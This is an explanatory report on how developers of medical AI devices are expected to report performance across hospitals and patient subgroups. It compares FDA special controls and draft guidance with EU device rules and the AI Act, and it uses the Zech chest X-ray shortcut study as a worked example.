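# Reporting medical AI performance across sites and patient subgroups before deployment: what regulators and professional bodies expect, and what developers publish

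## Why one overall accuracy figure is not enough

Medical AI here means software that uses a trained model to help clinicians find, measure or predict disease. For example, one program marks possible tumors on a mammogram, and another moves a head scan with a suspected bleed to the top of a radiologist's list. If the software is legally a medical device and uses its model for that medical purpose, it is an AI-enabled device.

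Before a medical AI device goes on sale, regulators and professional bodies expect its developer to show how well it performs at several sites (hospitals, clinics, laboratories or health systems), ideally ones that supplied none of the data used to develop the model. They also expect separate results for patient subgroups, defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race, disease stage or type of scanner.

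Some of these requests bind manufacturers, but many do not. A detailed American version, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is draft advice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalizing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

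### The basic measures

Testing a diagnostic model requires a reference standard, which is the best available determination of each patient's true condition, such as a biopsy result or the agreed reading of several specialists. This standard can be wrong, and specialists often disagree, so in its draft, FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they established the standard and how uncertain it is.

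Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears (true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives). Testers report the two separately because overall accuracy can mislead. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a device that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but detects no cases.

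Most models produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the device flags a case. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds, where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have the same AUC in two groups of patients even if one group generally scores lower. A shared threshold will then catch a smaller share of the diseased patients in that group.

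These measures can describe the performance of the model alone, in a standalone test, or of clinicians. In a reader study, clinicians interpret cases with and without the device, and the difference between the two results is the device's benefit.

### How an average conceals a weak group

Suppose a test includes 1,000 patients who have the disease, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The device flags 828 patients in group A (92%) and 70 in group B (70%), so its overall sensitivity is 89.8%. It misses three in ten patients in group B, but someone who sees only the overall figure would guess that it misses about one in ten in either group. Group B includes a tenth of the diseased patients but accounts for 30 of the 102 missed cases.

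The overall figure is an average weighted by group size (0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 70% = 89.8%), so a small group has little effect on it. If the device had missed every diseased patient in group B, overall sensitivity would still have been 82.8%. The weights also come from the test population, which may differ considerably from a hospital's own patients. At a clinic where half of the diseased patients belong to group B, the same device, with unchanged sensitivity in each group, would have an overall sensitivity of 81%. FDA gives this masking as one of its reasons for wanting subgroup results.

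Excluding images can also hide a device's weakness in one group. Many devices reject images that they grade as too poor to read. The FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) point out in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* that a stricter filter can make the same algorithm look better, because some of the rejected images are good pictures of difficult cases. If the filter in the example rejected images from 25 of the 30 group B patients whom the device would have missed, group B's sensitivity would be 70 of 75, or 93%. The gap with group A would disappear from the results, but those 25 people would still leave without a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues recommend checking what proportion of cases the filter drops and recalculating as if the device had got all of them wrong, which would bring group B back to 70%.

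### Two meanings of "validation"

Developers usually fit a model to training data, use separate tuning data to choose among versions and settings, and keep test data aside for a final measurement. Many machine-learning researchers call the tuning step "validation", but regulators use the word for the final test. FDA defines it as objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and advises manufacturers against applying the word to tuning. FDA's glossary of AI terms makes the same distinction. A "validation AUC" in a paper may therefore come from the cases developers used to pick their best version, in which case it will overstate the model's performance.

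Regulators call validation internal when it tests the finished model on held-out patients from the sites that supplied the development data, and external when it uses data from other sites. (Some statisticians, including Chen and colleagues, use "internal validation" more narrowly, for estimates that developers draw from the training data itself.) Randomly splitting one hospital's records keeps the test patients separate from the training patients, but both sets share scanners, staff, referral patterns and record-keeping habits. Chen and colleagues warn that such test data resemble the training data "too well" and lack the uncontrolled variation of ordinary practice, so the measured performance can be too high.

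### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

One reason for the inflated results is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the development data but has no medical link to the disease. If most of the sick patients were imaged on one scanner, a model can learn to separate sick from healthy patients by the traces that scanner leaves in the image. FDA's draft gives another example, the ruler that dermatologists lay beside suspicious moles. Internal validation cannot reveal these shortcuts, because the held-out images contain the same scanner traces and rulers.

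Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) show the mechanism in detail in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH, 112,120 images), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396) and Indiana University's patient care network (3,807). They trained a neural network of a then-standard design to detect pneumonia, once on NIH images, once on Mount Sinai images and once on both together. They held back a fifth of the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai for testing, and used the Indiana images only as an external test of the pneumonia models. The AUCs were as follows.

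| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (internal) | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 (internal) | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 (internal) | 0.815 |

The jointly trained model had an AUC of 0.931 on its own pooled test set but only 0.815 in Indiana. The practical difference was larger than the gap in AUC implies. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonias, the model would have wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled set and 77% of those in Indiana.

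In the bottom row of the table, the same model has an AUC of 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients, but 0.931 on the two groups combined. The pooled figure can be higher than both because the AUC measures how often a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so in nearly three quarters of such pairs from the pooled set, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a rule ignoring the images and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861.

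A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but it could identify the hospital from most regions of the image without the token. At Mount Sinai, a network also separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers worked out only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

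These findings do not prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a clue, so the team tested this by assembling cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two. As the gap between the hospitals' pneumonia rates widened, the model's internal score rose and its Indiana score fell. With a 5% rate at both hospitals, it scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana.

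The study's Indiana figures are imprecise because that site contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, and two of the five comparisons between internal and external performance showed no significant drop. The hospitals also differed in other ways: Indiana's patients were all outpatients, and the Mount Sinai labels counted a case as positive even when a radiologist raised pneumonia only as a possibility. Such differences could explain some of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, but not why the scores diverged when only the prevalence changed.

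Results from a 2018 network are weak evidence of how accurate current products are, but the problem lies in the data and can affect newer software too. Performance can also vary between groups of patients at the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a chest X-ray model for COVID-19 on two sets of patients from one institution, collected over overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on the set that had supplied the training data and 0.67 on the other.

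External validation can miss shortcuts that exist at every hospital, a problem Zech and colleagues also describe. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. It will still do well at any hospital where the test images include treated patients, but it could miss untreated patients in an emergency room, who still need the diagnosis. Adding more sites would not reveal the fault, but separate results for patients with and without a tube would. This is a good reason to ask for subgroup results as well as external validation.

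### Routes to market, and who sees the evidence

In the United States, the route to market depends mainly on risk. FDA sorts devices into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high), and most AI-enabled devices are in class II. For these, the manufacturer usually files a 510(k) notification showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The older device need not contain any AI. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer files a De Novo request. If FDA grants it, the agency creates a new device type, and later products of that type can use the 510(k) path. FDA can also attach special controls, which are binding requirements for every product of that type. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence. By June 2026 FDA had authorized about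 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

The European Union has no central agency that approves medical devices. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer compiles technical documentation, including a clinical evaluation. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body, which is an independent organization designated by a member state, then audits the manufacturer's quality system, reviews the documentation and issues a certificate. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher and so needs this certificate. Once it has the certificate, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the Union.

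Hospitals and patients see much less of the evidence than regulators do. FDA's reviewers can examine the full submission, which under FDA's draft should name the test sites and include the subgroup analyses. The public summary omits trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a 510(k) manufacturer may replace it with a statement promising to supply the information on request. In Europe the technical documentation stays with the manufacturer, the notified body and any national authority that demands it. The 2017 regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which leaves out much diagnostic imaging software. A parallel regulation for laboratory tests, including software that reads tissue slides, requires a summary for the two highest risk classes. A European hospital that wants results by site or subgroup for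 a class IIa imaging product has to ask the manufacturer or look for a published study.

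## United States: what the FDA requires and what it recommends

Manufacturers of class II devices must follow special controls because these are federal regulations. FDA guidance is not binding. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA explains that "should" means a suggestion, and that a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. The binding texts on sites and subgroups are short and leave much to the reviewer, and nearly all the detail is in guidance.

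### Where special controls come from

The FDA often writes special controls when it authorizes the first product of a new type. When it authorized Paige Prostate, a program that helps pathologists find prostate cancer on digital slides, it set requirements for labeling and performance testing. In a letter to Artera, the FDA (2025) assigned the company's prostate software to a second pathology type, for programs that analyze digital images to give a cancer prognosis.

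The agency also writes special controls when it moves a device type to a lower class. An order in the Federal Register (2020) moved "medical image analyzers" from class III to class II. These programs mark possible tumors on mammograms and breast ultrasound, nodules on chest X-rays and decay on dental X-rays. One commenter wanted FDA to make manufacturers collect data after sale and compare it with their premarket results. FDA declined. It said it had never required such studies in nearly 20 years of regulating these products and had received no reports of problems with them in the previous ten. The lack of reports is weak evidence of good performance, since a radiologist may never learn that the software missed a tumor. FDA can still order surveillance of a class II device under a separate power, but the special controls for this type concern premarket evidence.

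### The pathology rule

The FDA regulation at Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR), section 864.3750, covers software that analyzes scanned tissue slides and directs the pathologist to areas of concern. The full text is in *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

The training data must represent the conditions in which the device will be used, such as how laboratories fix and process tissue, difficult cases, multiple sites and patient demographics. The manufacturer must also test the finished device on an independent set of slides that includes clinically relevant subsets.

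The FDA also requires a precision study, which measures whether the device gives the same answer when the same specimen goes through it again. The study must cover variation between operators, within one scanner, between scanners and between sites. The required comparison between sites measures consistency, so a device that makes the same mistake at every site could still do well.

A reader study with pathologists measures accuracy. The slides must include enough cases from relevant groups of patients to give a performance estimate and a confidence interval for each subset. A confidence interval, usually set at 95%, is the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well. If a device finds 70 of 100 cancers in a subgroup, its sensitivity is 70%, with an interval from about 60% to 78%. If it finds 7 of 10, the estimate is still 70%, but the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The rule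 sets no minimum number of cases or maximum interval width, so FDA reviewers decide what is enough.

The rule's examples of subsets for the reader study are challenging diagnoses, other diseases the patient has, features that change how a biopsy looks, and scanning characteristics. It lists demographics in the labeling requirements instead, where the manufacturer must summarize results by "relevant confounders", meaning factors that can distort the apparent link between the device's output and the disease. The examples there are anatomical characteristics, patient demographics, medical history, user experience and scanning equipment, "as applicable". The label must also describe situations where the device may perform worse than expected, including in certain subpopulations, and any limitations in the data used to develop and test it.

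### The radiology rules

Section 892.2060 (eCFR, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*) covers software that helps a radiologist judge whether a lesion is likely to be cancer. The manufacturer must show that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population, and must also supply standalone results. The test data must contain enough cases from "important cohorts" to give an estimate and a confidence interval for each one. The examples are cohorts defined by confounders, effect modifiers (factors that change how well the device works), other diseases and how the image was acquired.

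The same sentence, with small changes, appears in section 892.2070 for the detection software that FDA reclassified in 2020 and in section 892.2080 for triage software, which reorders a radiologist's reading list. The labeling requirements for detection software in AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*, an unofficial copy, match those for diagnosis software. The order in FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* established another class II type, section 892.2090, for programs that both detect and diagnose, with its own special controls.

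The newest text is eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, dated June 17, 2026. It covers software that takes measurements from images and that the manufacturer may modify under a plan FDA has already reviewed. Its requirements are closer to FDA's recommendations than the 2020 rules are.

| Section of 21 CFR | Software | Examples of how the label should break down results | Demographics mentioned | Sites mentioned |
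|---|---|---|---|---|
| 864.3750 | Pathology assistance | Anatomy, demographics, medical history, user experience, scanner | Yes, for training data and for label results | Yes, for training data and the precision study |
| 892.2055 | Image measurement | "Relevant confounders", with no examples | Yes, for training data and in the label's description of the data | No |
| 892.2060 | Cancer diagnosis | Lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage, equipment | No | No |
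| 892.2070 | Detection | Lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage, equipment | No | No |
| 892.2080 | Triage | Lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage, equipment | No | No |

The lists are only examples, so a reviewer can treat sex or race as a relevant confounder and ask for results by sex or race. But a manufacturer of diagnosis software that reports results by lesion, organ, disease stage and scanner has covered every example in the text.

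The binding rules are even weaker on external validation. The pathology and image-measurement rules both require test data independent of the training data, but neither defines independence, so held-out patients from the same hospital could arguably qualify. The other three rules do not mention independence in their testing requirements.

The special controls require the labeling, the material that accompanies the device, to include the stratified results. A hospital that buys the product should therefore receive those results even if the public summary leaves them out.

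### The 2025 draft: which sites

The FDA issued its draft guidance for AI-enabled devices on January 7, 2025. The advice applies to 510(k), De Novo and PMA submissions. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the "B-list", to be published only if resources allowed, and the fiscal year ended without it. The priorities Taylor reported in October 2026 moved the final version up to the first tier, so the guidance was still a draft then.

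FDA says the manufacturer should name every clinical site or institution that supplied data, give each one a unique identifier, use it consistently throughout the submission, and state when the data were collected. The manufacturer should also explain how it kept the test data away from the developers and justify why the test is a robust external validation. FDA writes that test data should generally come from sites other than those that supplied the development data.

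FDA also recommends that test sites resemble the places where clinicians will use the device. It considers a single site useful for early work but generally not enough to judge whether the data represent the intended patients. It suggests a mix of settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital, and says that "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites (or health care systems)" may be appropriate. That number is an example in a nonbinding draft, so three sites are neither required nor guaranteed to satisfy FDA.

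A manufacturer that submits foreign data should explain how the foreign patients compare with the American population in demographics and in how common the disease is, how it presents and how it progresses. It should also compare medical practice in the two places. The FDA is concerned that a model can pick up local patterns that users cannot see, so it may want a higher proportion of American data for an AI-enabled device than for a traditional one. It gives no percentage, but it encourages manufacturers to ask for feedback through its Q-Submission program before they file.

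### The 2025 draft: which subgroups, and how many patients

FDA wants the plan for subgroup analysis in writing before the study begins, as part of the statistical analysis plan. An analyst who chooses the subgroups after seeing the results can, even without meaning to, pick the divisions that look best. According to the draft, subgroups should generally include:

- sex, age, race and ethnicity;
- disease variables, such as severity or subtype;
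- the site that supplied the data;
- the equipment, such as the brand of camera;
- where relevant, conditions of use (including the user's level of skill) and device configurations.

The FDA's list also includes any other confounding factor that might affect performance, and it goes well beyond the examples in the 2020 radiology rules. Because site counts as a subgroup, a manufacturer that follows the advice reports results for each hospital as well as the pooled figure.

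The number of patients needed in a subgroup depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim. A specific claim about a subgroup should rest on a statistically significant result in that subgroup, and the study should include enough of its members for adequate power (the probability of confirming a true claim). For example, suppose a manufacturer wants to claim a sensitivity above 80% in patients over 75, and the true sensitivity is 90%. By a standard calculation, the study needs roughly 110 diseased patients over 75 for an 80% chance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 80%. Without a specific claim, FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" in each subgroup, so that the results have meaning and context, and does not expect enough patients for a formal test.

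This rule is practical because a study with full power in every subgroup would be very large. But it also lets a manufacturer avoid the more demanding standard by making no claim about any group, while still selling the device for use in all of them.

Some image archives do not record race or ethnicity. The FDA does not rule out these data, but it asks manufacturers to explain why the information is missing, why the evaluation is acceptable without demographic subgroup results, and how they have controlled the resulting risks.

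An appendix on performance validation explains how to calculate the figures. The main result should normally come with a two-sided 95% confidence interval, and FDA generally does not accept a conclusion that rests on the point estimate alone. If one patient contributes several images, the calculation must allow for their similarity. Ten images from each of 100 patients provide less information than one image from each of 1,000 patients, and treating them as equivalent makes the interval too narrow. Developers should not adjust the model after they see the test results, and they should account for any repeated testing.

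The FDA writes that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group and so narrow the device's intended population. It also warns that telling users about a significant risk in some patients may not be an adequate control by itself.

### A worked example, and its weak points

The FDA ends the draft with an invented 510(k) summary for software that screens for "Disease X" from an electrocardiogram (ECG). The fictional company trained its model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients at five American health systems. Sensitivity was 84% and specificity 83%. The summary also reports sensitivity, and the share of flagged patients who have the disease, by race, age group, brand of ECG machine and hospital.

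The FDA leaves the subgroup confidence intervals blank and tells manufacturers to supply them in a real summary, but the other numbers are enough to estimate them. One patient in five, 5,000 in all, had the disease. If their racial mix matches that of the whole sample, Wilson's formula, a common method for proportions, gives the intervals below.

| Group | Share of sample | Patients with the disease (estimated) | Sensitivity in FDA's example | Approximate 95% interval |
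|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84% to 86% |
| Black or African American | 13.6% | 680 | 82.9% | 80% to 86% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 1.3% | 65 | 81.6% | 71% to 89% |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 0.3% | 15 | 83.6% | 59% to 95% |

For its overall results, the fictional study requires the lower end of the interval to reach 75% for sensitivity and 50% for the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In the last two rows of the table, the lower end for sensitivity falls below 75%. Even a study of 25,000 patients, far larger than most, provides little information about a group that makes up 0.3% of the sample. Without the interval, a reader would find 83.6% reassuring.

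The example also departs from good practice in places. It excludes patients whose records lack age or race, which keeps the subgroup tables complete but removes people who may differ from the rest. FDA asks manufacturers to make clear whether training and test sites overlap, but the example labels the two training hospitals A and B and the five test sites A to E without stating whether A and B are the same places in both lists.

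The comparison with the predicate, the older device to which the company claims equivalence, is more misleading. It lists a sensitivity of 87% for the new device and 82% for the predicate, but the 87% comes from data the developers set aside during tuning. Sensitivity in the external test was 84%, which reduces the advantage from five points to two and falls within the predicate's confidence interval of 78% to 85%.

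### What the public should see

The regulation on 510(k) summaries requires enough detail to explain why FDA found the device substantially equivalent to an older one. FDA's draft guidance recommends that the summary also state that the device uses AI, how it uses it, and what class of model it contains. The summary should describe the size and source of the development and test data, the demographics of both the data and the intended patients, and how the company kept the two datasets independent. It should also report the statistical confidence of the predictions and any plan for updates.

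That list does not include performance by subgroup. The invented summary includes it in full, so FDA evidently considers it good practice, but a company could supply every recommended item without publishing any subgroup results.

The FDA also suggests a model card, a short standard description of a model and its performance. Its sample card has entries for the data sources, the reference standard, accuracy with confidence intervals, known biases or failure modes, and patient populations that the training or test data represent poorly. Both the card and its format are optional. For a hospital, the entry on poorly represented populations may be the most useful, because a good average does not show how well the model works for those patients.

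### Older guidance and the diversity action plan

FDA also has guidance on radiology detection software, which recommends how to meet the testing requirements of section 892.2070. The edition revised after the 2020 reclassification does not cover diagnosis software. For subgroup data in general, the January 2025 draft refers manufacturers to separate guidance documents on sex-specific data in device studies, on data by age, race and ethnicity, and on how to collect race and ethnicity data. All of these are recommendations, and they were written for studies that enroll patients, so a manufacturer that tests software on stored images has to adapt them.

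The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 requires sponsors of certain device studies to give FDA a diversity action plan, which sets goals for enrolling different groups of patients. This applies only to studies that begin enrollment at least 180 days after FDA publishes final guidance on the plans. FDA issued a draft in June 2024 and took it off its website in January 2025, but has not published a final version, so the requirement is not yet in force. Even once in force, it would probably do little for the many AI-enabled devices that companies test on existing records, as in FDA's own example, because those studies don't enroll patients.

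### Generative AI devices

Special controls written for software that flags a lesion fit poorly with generative AI, which produces text or images and can give different answers to the same question. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device, although in March the agency had granted a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review.

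FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices in August 2026 and took comments until October 19. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper. One group of them concerns a "competency-based" approach to evaluating devices before sale. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, a manufacturer would test the device on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm its performance in clinical use.

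The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring. If it did, some evidence about subgroups for whom the device performs poorly, or about hospitals new to it, might not arrive until patients were using the product. *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

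### Software that FDA does not review

The FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition in 2016, including administrative software, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support. To be excluded, decision support must, among other conditions, let a health professional independently check the basis for its recommendations. Two other federal rules apply to some of the software that hospitals use without FDA review.

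The health IT certification rule applies to developers who seek federal certification for their electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to meet the requirements of some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified system has had to give users "source attributes", which cover the training data, the external validation process, and measures of validity and fairness. The rule requires disclosure but not testing, so a developer with no external results can report that the information is unavailable. In December 2025 the office that runs the program proposed removing these model-card requirements, so a hospital that relies on them would need to check whether the removal has taken effect.

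Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and it applies to the hospital instead of the developer. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the rule, but only to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity.

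The duty to identify tools is worded in terms of their inputs, so it does not clearly cover a chest X-ray model that receives only the image and no race variable, even if the model misses more disease in Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital, but without subgroup results from the developer, the hospital may have no way to discover the problem before using the model.

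## European Union, United Kingdom and international rules

The binding rules on sites and subgroups are short in the European Union, as in the United States. Manufacturers must already follow two device regulations from 2017, which have no rules specific to trained models. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties on representative data, bias and accuracy. These duties will apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028, but a proposal now before the European Parliament could remove most of them before then.

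### What the device regulations require now

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers most clinical software, including programs that read scans. It requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data to confirm that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. The manufacturer first writes a plan that names the intended patient groups, the indications and contraindications, and the outcomes it will use to judge benefit. It can then draw on its own studies, published research or data from an equivalent device, but it must justify the amount of evidence. Any clinical investigation (a study of the device in patients) must take place in conditions that represent normal use in the target population.

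The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers laboratory tests, including software that analyzes tissue slides. Its equivalent is the performance evaluation, in which the manufacturer must show that the feature the test measures has an established link to the disease, that the test measures it correctly and repeatably, and that the results match patients' actual condition. The regulation calls this last part clinical performance, and its examples of measures include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. The plan for a clinical performance study must describe how well the participants represent the target population. Manufacturers can sometimes use curated databases or registries instead of fresh specimens, according to *IVDR Regulatory Guidance*, a summary of EU guidance by the company mednet-ecrep. Archived slides from several laboratories could therefore be enough.

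Both regulations require evidence that fits the target population the manufacturer declares. Neither sets a minimum number of sites, lists demographic subgroups or requires external validation. For example, a company that sells a lung-nodule detector for adults needs data that represent adults, and the notified body decides whether a test set with few patients over 80 is good enough.

A notified body does not necessarily read every product's evidence before the product goes on sale. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board describe the sampling rules in joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6. A notified body must assess the file of at least one representative device before it issues a certificate (MDCG, 2025). It does this for each generic group of devices in classes IIb (MDR) and C (IVDR), and for each broader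 category in classes IIa and B. The same sampling will continue under the AI Act. A company with several class IIa imaging products could therefore sell one whose test results the notified body has not yet examined.

Some older products have had even less scrutiny, because the directives that preceded the MDR let manufacturers self-certify some diagnostic software as class I. Those products may stay on sale until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer met interim deadlines and has not changed them significantly.

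### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's main duties fall on "high-risk" systems. An AI-enabled device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it and the AI is itself a medical device or a safety component of one. In practice, this covers class IIa and above under the MDR, and class B and above under the IVDR. MDCG's table leaves out most class I software and tools that a hospital builds for its own use. A hospital that develops its own sepsis predictor would therefore usually fall outside the rules below.

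*Article 10*, the European Commission's official online copy of the amended text, contains the rules on data. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the manufacturer intends the system to be used, and take account of the geographical, behavioral or functional setting of use as far as the intended purpose requires.

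The last of these rules is the closest the act comes to requiring data from several sites. A manufacturer that tests only at university hospitals and sells to rural clinics would struggle to argue that its data reflect the setting where the system is used. But the act does not specify a number of sites. It defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, and does not require them to come from other hospitals. It also uses "validation data" to mean the data developers use for tuning, a usage the FDA advises manufacturers to avoid.

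Article 10 also lets a combination of datasets meet the representativeness standard. A manufacturer could argue that its training and test data together represent older women, even if nearly all of the older women are in the training set, leaving too few in the test set to calculate a useful sensitivity for them.

The act requires the manufacturer to examine its data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The manufacturer must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and must identify gaps in the data. The act does not specify how to measure bias or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. MDCG notes that the act also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The manufacturer chooses these itself, but cannot choose them after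 seeing the results.

Checking for bias by race or ethnicity requires data that European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a, which replaces an earlier paragraph of Article 10, permits manufacturers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), manufacturers must show that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, limit reuse of the sensitive data, secure them, and delete them after correcting the bias. The duty to look for bias in high-risk devices comes from Article 10, not Article 4a. The permission helps only if the data exist, and many European hospitals do not record ethnicity.

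The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the manufacturer to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires the instructions to give performance for specific persons or groups "when appropriate", but does not define when that is. The device in the first section's example, which found 92% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, could be sold with only its overall sensitivity of 89.8% declared if its manufacturer judged a breakdown inappropriate. That would be hard to defend given the large gap, because the instructions must also describe known circumstances that affect accuracy. However, a manufacturer that never calculated sensitivity by group would have less to disclose, because this requirement covers only known circumstances.

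The act's requirements for technical documentation are stricter. Annex IV lists the degree of accuracy for specific persons or groups on which the system is intended to be used, without the words "when appropriate". The notified body can therefore expect subgroup results that the hospital may not receive.

### How MDCG 2025-6 joins the two regimes

Manufacturers will have to comply with both the AI Act and the device regulations. MDCG advises them to add the act's requirements to their existing quality system and testing, and the act calls for a single set of technical documentation. The guidance also links the act's data rules to clinical evaluation, so that representative data become part of the clinical evidence.

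MDCG explains what representative means in more detail than either law. The data should cover relevant characteristics of the intended patients, such as age, sex, gender, race, ethnicity, location and medical condition, in a sample of adequate size. The results should generalize to the target population and help to identify subgroups in which the model may underperform, including over time. This comes close to the FDA's request for subgroup analysis, but MDCG gives no method for it and does not ask for results by hospital.

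The MDCG guidance is not binding and carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's official position. The Commission is to write general guidelines on Article 10, guidance on medical devices is to follow, and a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting standards on data and bias. Until these are published, manufacturers have little information on how many patients make a dataset "sufficiently" representative.

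### The delay to August 2028

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed that date by a year. Parliament approved the amendment on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval on June 29, and the Official Journal published the amendment on July 24 as Regulation 2026/1744.

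The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that technical standards and the national bodies for assessing compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. It brings forward the permission to process sensitive data so that manufacturers can begin bias checks before the main duties start.

If a manufacturer has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless it significantly changes the design after that date. Software companies update their products often, so many will probably lose this exemption eventually. But a company could hold back an improvement, including one that fixes poor performance in a subgroup, to avoid a new assessment.

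Beyond a delay, the device makers' trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted AI requirements to sit only in the device regulations, to avoid overlapping obligations. Parliament had also proposed this, but the final compromise kept medical devices under both regimes, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. As a smaller concession, lawmakers required the Commission to adopt acts by August 2, 2027 that specify where it will limit AI Act duties because product law already gives equivalent protection, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission would struggle to call the device regulations equivalent on bias, since MDCG notes that they "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems."

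### A separate proposal could change the picture again

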